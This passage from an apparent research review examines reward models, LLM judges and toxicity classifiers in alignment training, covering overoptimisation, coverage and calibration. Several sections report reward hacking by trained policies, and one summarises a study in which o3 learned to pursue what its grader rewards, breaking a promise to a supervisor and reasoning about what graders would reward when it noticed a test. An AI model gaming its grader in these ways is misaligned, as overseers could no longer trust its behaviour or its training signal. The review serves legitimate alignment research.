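*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate scorer. These policies tend to write longer and longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the problem.

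Judges that apply written criteria show the pattern too. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72 per cent. In a run on scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

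### Distilling a judge into a preference model

Constitutional AI doesn't run the judge during reinforcement learning, so an answer can't mislead the judge's reasoning at that stage. But the preference model can still score unfamiliar text wrongly, as any classifier can, and it has learned from any mistakes in the judge's labels.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compares two models that score the steps of a solution, one trained on labels and the other without them. Policies hacked the two in different ways. When the researchers used the first model's training procedure with the second model's pattern of labels, the first model's trivial form of hacking disappeared. They conclude that the type of hacking depends mainly on the labels, not on the training procedure. If that holds for conduct as well as mathematics, it is some evidence that a preference model will keep many of its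 judge's biases.

Constitutional AI's over-trained policies are a likely example of reward gaming. Anthropic's researchers found that policies trained for too long became too harsh with people who asked about harmful things, or ended most replies to red-team prompts with the same reassurance that the user was valued and cared for. Rewriting the principles seemed to help, which suggests that the judge's labels partly caused the harshness.

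The repeated reassurance is harder to trace. A kind sentence may well improve a single reply, and it becomes a fault only when it appears in nearly all of them. The preference model scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect the repetition. A judge that rated each reply directly couldn't detect it either.

Distillation therefore replaces one of the judge's weaknesses with one of a classifier's and probably leaves the rest. None of these studies compares attacks on a judge with attacks on the preference model distilled from it, so the net effect is unknown. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people preferred the policy trained directly on a small judge's scores to the one trained through a preference model. This hints that, at least for summaries, unfamiliar text harmed the preference model more than misled reasoning harmed the judge.

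### What the defences achieve

**The KL penalty** deters gibberish well but fluent exploits much less. Suppose the starting model would end one reply in a thousand with a particular reassurance. A policy that ends every reply with it loses about 6.9β, one twenty-fourth of what the sentiment policy lost for its gibberish line in the earlier example.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty improved the true score no more than stopping training early would have. Policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same true score at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Huang and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, so their results show how the verifiers perform without that protection. Rahman and colleagues used one, but with a coefficient (β) of only 0.001.

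Using several principles makes any single quirk less rewarding. Anthropic's researchers found that 16 principles made the preference model more robust, but they gave no measurements. Policies still over-trained on the model's fixed blend of principles.

Yang and colleagues drop a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, so the policy can't rely on any one criterion. With about half the criteria dropped, the stronger judge's average score late in the scientific run was 57.4 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent for the full rubric. In the medical run it was 30.1 per cent, compared with 28.2. The method slowed over-optimisation but didn't stop it. Peak scores were about the same as with the full rubric, and the score in the scientific run still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points for the full rubric.

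Retraining the scorer on the policy's latest outputs should help it score unfamiliar text. It helps less with a judge's biases if the same judge supplies the new labels, because the judge will probably repeat its mistakes. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and scorer that adapt to each other can end up with the same blind spots.

There is little direct evidence on retraining, but Lyu and colleagues tested something simpler. In two runs, they blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first and repeated the training. The policy came to rely on another trick, only 10 steps later than it had on the first in one run and 20 steps later in the other. Patching exploits one at a time could therefore take a long time, although each patch removes a real fault.

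**Held-out scorers**, which are not used in training, have the best record at detecting hacking. Scoring with GPT-4o revealed the collapse in Huang and colleagues' run, and the stronger judge's scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment would have led a developer to stop near step 240. That judge cost 20 times as much as the one used in training, which is why developers use such models for occasional checks rather than for every reward.

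A held-out scorer can share the faults of the training reward, particularly if it uses the same criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this with the medical policy trained under the stronger judge. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9 per cent depended on avoiding faults or getting facts right. A better judge can't fix this, because it applies the same unbalanced rubric more accurately.

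The same paper proposes a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers measure how much less likely those answers become when they remove the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. This check helps a developer decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

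### Models that learn what their grader wants

All these defences assume that a policy finds hacks by chance, but a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

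The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively. On 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely on average to follow the grader over users or developers during training, though the increase varied by test. When the conflict in the documents was between users and developers, with no grader involved, the model's behaviour changed comparatively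 little.

Training on reward hacking made a model shift further towards whatever the grader was said to prefer. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the version trained to cheat.

The study doesn't compare classifiers with judges, but the problem could arise with either. Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't penalise the approval-seeking model. If developers catch misbehaviour and train against it, the model may learn only that this grader rewards something else.

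Held-out scorers may not detect it either. When Højmark and colleagues stated the preferences in the prompt instead of instilling them by fine-tuning, some models recognised that they were being tested. One chose what the user wanted and wrote in its reasoning that it did so because graders would reward that choice.

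## Coverage: what each kind of reward can assess

A scorer can give the wrong reward even when no policy is gaming it. A toxicity classifier passes the friendly advice on hacking a neighbour's wifi because it doesn't check for danger. It can also misjudge toxicity itself. If a user asks why a certain slur is offensive, and the chatbot quotes the word, explains its history and condemns it, the classifier may give the reply a bad score because most of its training texts that contained the word were abusive.

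These failures need different remedies. A second scorer for dangerous advice would catch the wifi reply, but it wouldn't correct the score for the explanation of the slur. For that, the classifier would need training examples in which people quote slurs without abusing anyone.

### How a classifier's errors reach the model

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) measured the effects of using toxicity classifiers to detoxify a language model. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried three ways of making it less toxic: removing documents with high Perspective scores from the training data, rejecting outputs that a second classifier scored as toxic, and using a small classifier to steer the model's internal activations. Each method pushes the model away from text that a classifier scores as toxic, as a classifier reward does,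 though none of them is reinforcement learning.

The methods worked very well by Perspective's scores. For 44 per cent of non-toxic prompts, at least one of the original model's 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Combining the strictest data filter with the output filter reduced this to 1 per cent, and reduced the figure for toxic prompts from 87 to 8 per cent.

Welbl and colleagues then had 49 people rate continuations, 300 for each method, with at least three ratings per text. Toxicity also fell according to the human ratings. But after the strongest interventions, most of the texts that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic (above 0.75) were false alarms. One reason was the word "gay", which appeared in 30.2 per cent of the outputs scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest data filter.

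As training makes toxic outputs rarer, a larger share of the texts a classifier flags are harmless, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones. If 1,000 of a model's 10,000 outputs are toxic, it flags 900 of them and 180 harmless ones, so 83 per cent of the flagged texts are toxic. Once training has cut the toxic outputs to 50, it flags 45 of them and 199 harmless ones, so only 18 per cent are toxic. Further training against the same classifier would then mostly remove harmless text.

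Welbl and colleagues use the word "coverage" for the trained model's ability to handle text on a topic or in a dialect, not for the range of a scorer. Their results connect the two. They measured how well the models with filtered training data predicted various texts, using the loss, which is higher when predictions are worse. Filtering raised the loss for every group, but not equally:

- The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, it did worse on the women.
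- Text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict of any ethnic group's, and filtering harmed it most.
- Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English (5.53 against 4.77), and the gap widened.

Perspective also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When the prompts were tweets in African-American English, the original model had a 72 per cent chance of producing a continuation that Perspective classified as toxic, compared with 59 per cent for the other dialect. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found almost no difference in average toxicity (0.11 and 0.10).

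The loss can also hide damage. Suppose an output filter lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text. The filtered model's probability for a text is then at least ε times the original's, so on a document of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

−ln(ε)/n

If a filter blocked 99 per cent of texts about female actors and nothing else, the model would write about these women up to 100 times less often. But its loss on a 100-token text would rise by no more than 0.046, which a developer could easily overlook.

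### A benchmark built to defeat Perspective

Two years later, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, compared Perspective with GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. Their benchmark, SASS, has 250 short statements in ten categories, eight of which cover harms that toxicity classifiers tend to miss, such as blackmail, gaslighting and sarcasm. For example, Perspective gave "We don't admit people from your race in this forum" a toxicity score of only 35.8 per cent.

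Perspective recognised 5 per cent of the toxic statements, and GPT-3 recognised 52 per cent when its prompt included a few examples. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of toxic statements caught with the share of flagged statements that were toxic, were 0.08 and 0.61. Without examples, GPT-3's F1 score was 0.31.

The test was biased against Perspective. Piedras and colleagues tested 15 of the 25 statements in each category on Perspective first to make sure they scored below 0.5, then used what they had learned to write the other ten. They also supplied the human toxicity ratings themselves. GPT-3's score is less impressive than it looks, because 72.4 per cent of the statements are toxic by those ratings, and a program that called everything toxic would have an F1 score of 0.84. On 1,000 tweets from an independent hate-speech test, the gap between the systems nearly disappeared, with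 0.48 for Perspective and 0.52 for GPT-3.

GPT-3 covered more kinds of harm than Perspective but made one of the same mistakes, labeling harmless swearing as toxic. SASS includes 18 harmless statements with swear words, such as excited congratulations. Perspective labeled all 18 toxic, and GPT-3 labeled 15.

### Classifiers that read the policy

Both systems are now far out of date, and there are now options besides a small classifier and a general chatbot. Several developers have trained models that classify text under whatever policy the prompt contains. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two such models, which anyone can download. They reason about the policy and the text before giving a label. A gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and start using it the same day.

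Such a model does a classifier's job, but it counts as a judge model here because its criterion is part of the input. OpenAI still used human labels to train the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is based, rewarding it for matching experts' judgements. The tool learned from those labels how to apply policies in general, so a new policy doesn't need its own labels.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model receives several policies at once and must label the text correctly under all of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did so 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 43.2 per cent for GPT-5, a much larger general model, in its reasoning mode, and 32.5 per cent for the model from which OpenAI had built gpt-oss-safeguard. Accuracy on each individual policy can be much higher than these figures.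 For example, a model that was right 86 per cent of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47 per cent of the time.

*CoPE* (2025) compares a 9-billion-parameter model that reads a policy with fixed classifiers, using its developers' own test sets. On hate speech, CoPE had an F1 score of 91 per cent, GPT-4o had 87 and Llama Guard 3, a fixed classifier from Meta, had 74. On sexual content, Llama Guard 3 had 83 per cent, and CoPE and GPT-4o both had 84. The developers left fixed classifiers out of the results for harms outside those classifiers' categories, because they did so badly that including them seemed unfair.

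Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison in *Shieldstral*. The Shieldstral model, which has only 3 billion parameters, reads a yes-or-no question and a text, and its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The researchers tested ten models on a new list of 52 harms, none of which matched a training category exactly. The table gives F1 scores for five of these harms. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are fixed classifiers, and the other two models in the table read the policy.

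| Harm | WildGuard-7B | Qwen3Guard-8B | Shieldstral-3B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 64.0 | 86.4 | 94.6 | 90.1 |
| Physical violence | 55.7 | 72.1 | 87.8 | 93.4 |
| Doxxing (publishing private details) | 70.5 | 40.5 | 87.5 | 93.4 |
| Plagiarism | 38.1 | 55.8 | 92.7 | 96.6 |
| Defamation | 50.0 | 39.3 | 91.9 | 67.6 |

Overall, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 per cent and Shieldstral 91.3. The fixed classifiers do badly partly because the test pairs each text that violates the policy in question with one that violates a neighbouring policy. If the question is about physical violence, the paired text might describe a kidnapping, and the right answer for that text is "no". A classifier that only separates safe from unsafe will flag both. If half the texts match the question, flagging everything gives an F1 score of 67 per cent, and many of the fixed classifiers'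 scores are near or below that. The test shows that these classifiers can't tell harms apart on request, but they may still notice harm.

### Policies the classifier has not seen

Good results on a new list of harms don't prove that a model can follow any policy. Calvi and colleagues tested versions of Shieldstral on a separate validation set, where the right answer was "yes" (a violation) in about 62 per cent of cases. A version trained only on public safety datasets was right 62.7 per cent of the time, no better than always answering "yes". It missed more than half the violations, although 91 per cent of the cases it flagged were violations.

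Accuracy rose to 77.6 per cent when the researchers added 4.4 million training examples written by a language model. The language model had rewritten harmless texts so that each violated one category but not a similar one, so Shieldstral had to use the exact question to classify them correctly. Averaging the weights of several versions raised accuracy to 86.1 per cent. A classifier therefore seems to need specific training to follow an unfamiliar policy, and ordinary safety labels don't provide it, even in large numbers.

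*PolicyMem* (2026) trained a classifier on four lists of harms and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five lists in turn. The average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, was 0.958 on familiar lists and 0.930 on new ones. The drop is small, but the test is easier than Shieldstral's because published lists of harms overlap a good deal and the classifier only has to separate unsafe texts from safe ones.

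Policies that disagree about the same content are harder. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports an experiment with five image policies, ranging from one that permits everything to one that permits only the mildest content. Models trained on an extreme policy did badly on the others. A model trained only on the most permissive policy labeled every image safe and scored zero under the other four. This isn't surprising, since its training included no examples of images labeled unsafe, but a developer who trains a guard model on a single company's rules faces a milder form of the same risk.

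A written policy also changes only the criteria a model applies, not which inputs it can interpret, so a developer can't fix poor performance in a language by rewriting the policy. On harmful prompts in English, Shieldstral and WildGuard both scored 91.4 per cent. In Arabic, Shieldstral scored 77.9 per cent and WildGuard 33.5, while PolyGuard, a fixed classifier trained on 17 languages, scored highest at 85.6. In Indonesian, Shieldstral scored 55.5 per cent and gpt-oss-safeguard 78.5.

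### How far principles can stretch

Written principles can widen coverage without new labels because a general language model's training text describes far more qualities than any labelling project could include. A principle specifies which of them the model should judge. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) investigated how specific the principle has to be.

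The researchers wanted preference models that penalise a chatbot for expressing five traits, including a desire for power, for self-preservation and for copying itself. They wrote four principles for each trait. Language models wrote the questions and pairs of answers, and a judge model with 175 billion parameters labelled the pairs following the Constitutional AI method, with no human labels. The researchers then repeated the labelling on the same questions and answers with nine general principles based only on what is good for humanity, so that any difference in the resulting preference model would come from the principles.

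The tests were nine sets of roughly 1,000 questions, most with one risky and one harmless answer. On some traits, the general principles did nearly as well as the specific ones. They did worst on a chatbot's insistence on having its own identity, where the preference model chose the harmless answer only about 60 per cent of the time. A general principle covers only the harms that the judge connects with it, and Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected with the good of humanity.

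The general principles did better than the specific ones on ordinary harm. On 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had all agreed, a preference model trained with the general principles beat one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The model trained with the specific principles did worse than the one trained on human labels. Naming five traits had improved its judgement of those traits and related ones, but it judged everything else poorly.

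Kundu and colleagues also trained preference models of different sizes on the same labels. With the general principles, only the largest model, at 175 billion parameters, was good at recognising the traits, and the next largest, at 52 billion, was much worse. The smaller models had therefore failed to learn distinctions that were present in the labels. A developer who distils a judge into a small preference model can lose some of the coverage that the principles provided.

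More specific instructions help most when the categories are fine-grained. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderation system with 94 categories at its most detailed level. A general model given only the list of categories was right 46.7 per cent of the time. When the system also looked up relevant rules for each text and added them to the prompt, accuracy rose to 82.1 per cent, while false alarms on harmless text rose only from 6.4 to 7.1 per cent. But the F1 score averaged over categories was only 50.2 per cent, up from 8.1, so the model must still have handled many of the rarer categories badly.

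### Accuracy by domain

A reward has to cover more than safety. *RewardBench: Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether scorers rate the better of two answers higher in chat, safety, and reasoning. The paper calls many of these scorers "classifiers", but nearly all are general preference models, so their results don't show how a toxicity or entailment classifier would do.

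In 2024, the best preference model scored 89.0 per cent overall and the best open judge, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, scored 75.4. The gap was wider on safety, where the scores were 92.2 and 69.2. Average scores could also hide opposite faults. The scorer UltraRM-13b preferred a refusal for only 18 per cent of dangerous requests, but preferred a real answer for 95 per cent of harmless requests that contained alarming words. A scorer based on the chatbot Qwen1.5-14B preferred refusals for 93 per cent of the dangerous requests, but real answers for only 42 per cent of the harmless ones. Used as rewards, the first would push a policy towards answering dangerous requests and the second towards refusing harmless ones.

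*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. In most domains, the scorer now picks the best of four answers, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. The table compares the leading preference model, which has 8 billion parameters, with two general models used as judges. "Focus" means staying on topic, and "ties" tests whether a scorer treats equally good answers alike while still ranking them above wrong ones.

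| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 (preference model) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | Claude Opus 4 (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 |

Judges had nearly caught up by 2025, and Gemini was 12 points ahead in mathematics, where a scorer has to work out the answer. Developers have since replaced both judges with much stronger models. The preference model's lead on safety may also come partly from the set-up, because the benchmark has its own rules about which requests a chatbot should refuse, and a judge that doesn't receive those rules has to guess them.

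High accuracy doesn't guarantee a good reward either. Malik and colleagues found that training could go considerably worse when the preference model and the policy came from different families of language models, so a developer can't choose a preference model by its leaderboard ranking alone.

### Where a narrow scorer still wins

When a program can check a criterion, neither a preference model nor a judge is needed. RewardBench 2's hardest domain includes instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and the researchers produced the answer key with short programs that check each rule exactly. The best scorer in the table got 66.3 per cent of the items in this domain right.

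Small classifiers also have an advantage on tasks with a fixed set of labels and plenty of examples. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared relatives of BERT, a small language model from 2018, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four such tasks, including film-review sentiment and news topics. The small models were about as accurate, and often more so, while costing 10 to 100 times less and responding 10 to 100 times faster. They were trained on between 25,000 and 560,000 labelled examples, whereas the large models were given at most a few examples per class in a prompt. OpenAI has also found that safety classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

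Those labels are the main expense. According to *LionGuard 2* (2025), small moderation classifiers often need more than a million labelled examples, which discourages developers from adapting them to local conditions. At Lambert's prices of roughly $1 for a human label and one cent for a judge's verdict, 25,000 human labels cost as much as 2.5 million verdicts, far more than a small training run uses. If the judge supplies the labels instead, they cost $250. A classifier trained on them would pay for itself after about 25,000 further answers if it costs almost nothing to run and its one criterion doesn't change.

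A judge that reasons before each verdict uses more computing power. Shieldstral answers with a single token, while gpt-oss-safeguard first writes out a long chain of reasoning. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16 per cent of all the computing power. To limit this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to pick out the relevant texts, and its reasoning model reviews only those. The small classifiers have to catch nearly everything relevant, even if they raise many false alarms, because the reasoning model can correct a false alarm but never receives a text they missed.

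## Calibration: whether the scores mean what they say

A classifier that picks out texts for a larger model to review only has to put each text on the right side of a cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5, a harmless text passes whether it scores 0.6 or 0.999. When the score is used as the reward in training, the policy learns to prefer the text that scores 0.999. An error in a score can therefore change what the policy writes, even if it wouldn't change which texts pass the filter.

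### Two answers and one inflated score

Suppose a policy has only two possible answers to a prompt, with starting probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. A toxicity classifier gives the common answer a 0.9 probability of being non-toxic and the rare answer 0.999. Their odds of being non-toxic are therefore 9 and 999, and a filter would pass both.

If the reward is the log-odds, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by its odds raised to the power 1/β, then rescales the results to sum to 1. When β is 1, the common answer's product is 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 and the rare answer's is 0.01 × 999 = 9.99, so the rare answer's share rises from 1 per cent to 9.99/18.90, or about 53 per cent. When β is 0.5, the odds are squared and the share rises to about 99 per cent.

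Suppose people check many answers of both kinds and find that 90 per cent of each are non-toxic. A calibrated classifier would have given both answers 0.9, and training would not have changed the policy. With the inflated score and β at 1, training raises the classifier's average score from 0.90 to 0.95 while the true share of non-toxic answers stays at 90 per cent, which is a mild case of reward hacking.

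The form of the reward matters too. If the reward is the probability itself and β is 1, the rare answer's share rises only to 1.1 per cent. Log-odds magnify the differences between scores close to certainty. Errors are also hardest to detect there, because it takes several hundred labelled texts to tell whether a classifier is wrong once in 100 cases or once in 1,000. But if β is 0.001, as in some of the guard-model experiments, the rare answer's share would rise to effectively 100 per cent under either reward.

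### How to measure calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a scorer's predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total, acc(Bₘ) is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. An ECE of 10 per cent means that confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

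ECE is an average over texts, so it depends on which texts are included. In the example, the misjudged answer makes up 1 per cent of the starting policy's output, so the classifier's ECE on that output is only about 0.1 per cent. After training with β at 1, the ECE rises to about 5 per cent, because the policy writes the misjudged answer half the time. A developer who checked calibration only before training would have found almost no error.

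The bins can also hide errors. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result is sensitive to bin size. With bins 0.1 wide, scores of 0.91 and 0.999 fall into the same bin, although 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1 and 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1.

A scorer can have an ECE of zero without being able to distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones. If 90 per cent of texts are harmless, a program that gives every text a 0.9 probability of being harmless is perfectly calibrated. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore relies mainly on other measures, including the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability given to a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a scorer that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

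### Classifiers outside their training data

Guard models are usually overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them. On chatbots' responses, the best had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 11.4 per cent, and WildGuard, whose probabilities were later used as a reward, had 18.8 per cent. Several of the models, including WildGuard, made most of their predictions with more than 90 per cent confidence.

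The error also depended on which chatbot had written the responses. For the original Llama Guard, it ranged from 10.5 per cent on responses from Llama 2 to 49.4 per cent on those from a chatbot called Solar. This is a problem for training because the policy changes as it trains, so the error the developer measured beforehand may no longer apply.

A classifier can be accurate but poorly calibrated. On prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8 per cent and an ECE of 34.9 per cent. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were among the strongest classifiers in its tests, but their confidence was less reliable than that of a model with a different design. Qwen3Guard made substantially more errors with confidence above 90 per cent.

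Moving a classifier to a new kind of data can make calibration much worse. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), an image classifier trained on digits from two datasets had an ECE of 1.5 per cent on similar images and 16.2 per cent on digits from a third dataset. Such a move can harm a classifier's ranking of texts less than its probabilities. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) describes a toxicity scorer used to detect hate speech in 7,599 comments from another platform. The scorer ranked a hateful comment above a harmless one 81 per cent of the time, but its ECE was 29 per cent.

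Training a classifier to be fairer can introduce confident errors. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) compares an ordinary toxicity classifier with two versions trained to treat comments about identity groups more fairly. The fairer versions gave 1.5 to 4.3 per cent of harmless comments about these groups a toxicity above 0.99, while the ordinary classifier gave none of them a score that high. If the reward were the log-odds that a comment is non-toxic, each of these misjudged comments would receive less than −4.6, whereas a comment with a toxicity of 0.2 would receive 1.4. The policy would learn to avoid whatever the misjudged comments had in common.

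### Why reasoning makes a judge overconfident

Judge models vary just as much. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports ECEs from 12.7 to 36.8 per cent for general language models used as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest. Its error was only 3 per cent on harmful texts but 73 per cent on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged most of the harmless texts. If its scores were used as a reward, they would push a policy hard towards refusing. The model with the lowest ECE missed more harmful texts than any other, so a developer can't choose a judge by ECE alone.

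Bai and colleagues checked the soft labels in Constitutional AI on questions about which of two replies was more helpful, honest or harmless. The judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated when it answered without reasoning first. A soft label of 55 per cent trains the preference model to score the favoured reply 0.2 higher than the other, while a label of 95 per cent trains it to score that reply 2.9 higher. Rounding would turn both labels into 100 per cent, so the preference model would learn to treat a near-tie as a certainty.

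When the judge reasoned first, its probabilities went to nearly 0 or 1, because the final answer only repeated a choice it had already written down. If c is a piece of reasoning the judge might write, its overall probability of choosing reply A is

P(A) = Σ P(c) · P(A|c)

with the sum over every possible c. Suppose seven in ten pieces of reasoning would favour A and three would favour B. The overall probability is then about 70 per cent, but a program that reads the final token after one piece of reasoning finds a probability near 100 per cent or near zero. The judge's uncertainty lies in which reasoning it happens to write, and the last token no longer reflects it.

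Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this narrowing. They had GPT-4o score single answers from 1 to 9 and rescaled the scores to 0 to 1. The standard deviation of its probability distribution over the scores averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Across four judges, scoring was more accurate without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. But small judges often needed reasoning to choose accurately between two answers directly. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on one benchmark fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent.

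Bai and colleagues tried clamping the labels to between 20 and 80 per cent, which helped only slightly, before settling on 40 to 60 per cent. They judged this from the trained policies' responses and give no measurements. Clamping only limits the damage from a wrong label. It doesn't make the label calibrated, since a judge that is right nine times in ten should give 90 per cent, not 60. It also gives a slightly better reply and a far better one the same label.

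A more direct remedy is to have the judge reason several times and average the probabilities. Bai and colleagues found that averaging five attempts also made their judges slightly more accurate. But this multiplies the compute needed, and it restores the uncertainty only if the attempts disagree. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) resampled the reasoning of a 3-billion-parameter guard model, and only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text changed. The model made far more mistakes than that, so averaging would leave it nearly as overconfident as before.

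### Judges that use only a few scores

Developers can also ask a judge to state a score in its answer, but the scores tend to be coarse. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, asked Llama3-70B to rate how well responses followed each of 100 safety rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1, so many rules tied when the researchers tried to find the five on which two responses differed most.

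They therefore asked whether the response followed the rule, read the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", and rescaled the two to add up to 1. This gave finer scores but caused a new problem when a rule had nothing to do with the conversation, such as a rule about animal welfare applied to a question about cybercrime. Forced to choose, the model gave unstable probabilities. Li and colleagues added a third option, "Irrelevant", and used

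score = P(Yes) − P(No)

If the model gives 90 per cent to "Irrelevant", the score must lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so an irrelevant rule has little influence.

Newer judges give coarse scores too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values, and 66.5 per cent of comparisons between similar answers to the same prompt were ties. On another set of 7,000 pairs, having GPT-5 compare the answers directly cut ties from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference ratings differed, the direct comparison picked the better answer 78.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish many of the answers it had scored the same.

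Token probabilities don't always help in judging how sure a verdict is. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) found that they rise above 0.999 when a judge has to answer in a structured format, so they barely distinguish sure verdicts from doubtful ones. In three Qwen3.5 models, the probabilities were on average higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. The paper instead estimated confidence from the judge's reasoning, using signs such as whether its separate checks agreed with the verdict. On the Qwen models, this method gave higher confidence to a right verdict than to a wrong one 56 to 70 per cent of the time, a modest improvement on guessing.

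Asking a model to state a probability can give better calibration than using its token probabilities. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 how likely one answer was to be better than the other, the average error was 12 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for token probabilities. *Safety-Flag* reports the same advantage for every model it covers, although the stated confidence was only a whole number from 1 to 10. Developers may therefore have to choose between fine-grained scores and well-calibrated ones. The scores from Bai and colleagues' judge were both, perhaps because it was a pretrained model not yet trained as a chatbot.

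### Correcting the scores

The simplest corrections adjust the log-odds after training. Temperature scaling divides them by a number T, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 makes every score less confident. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.

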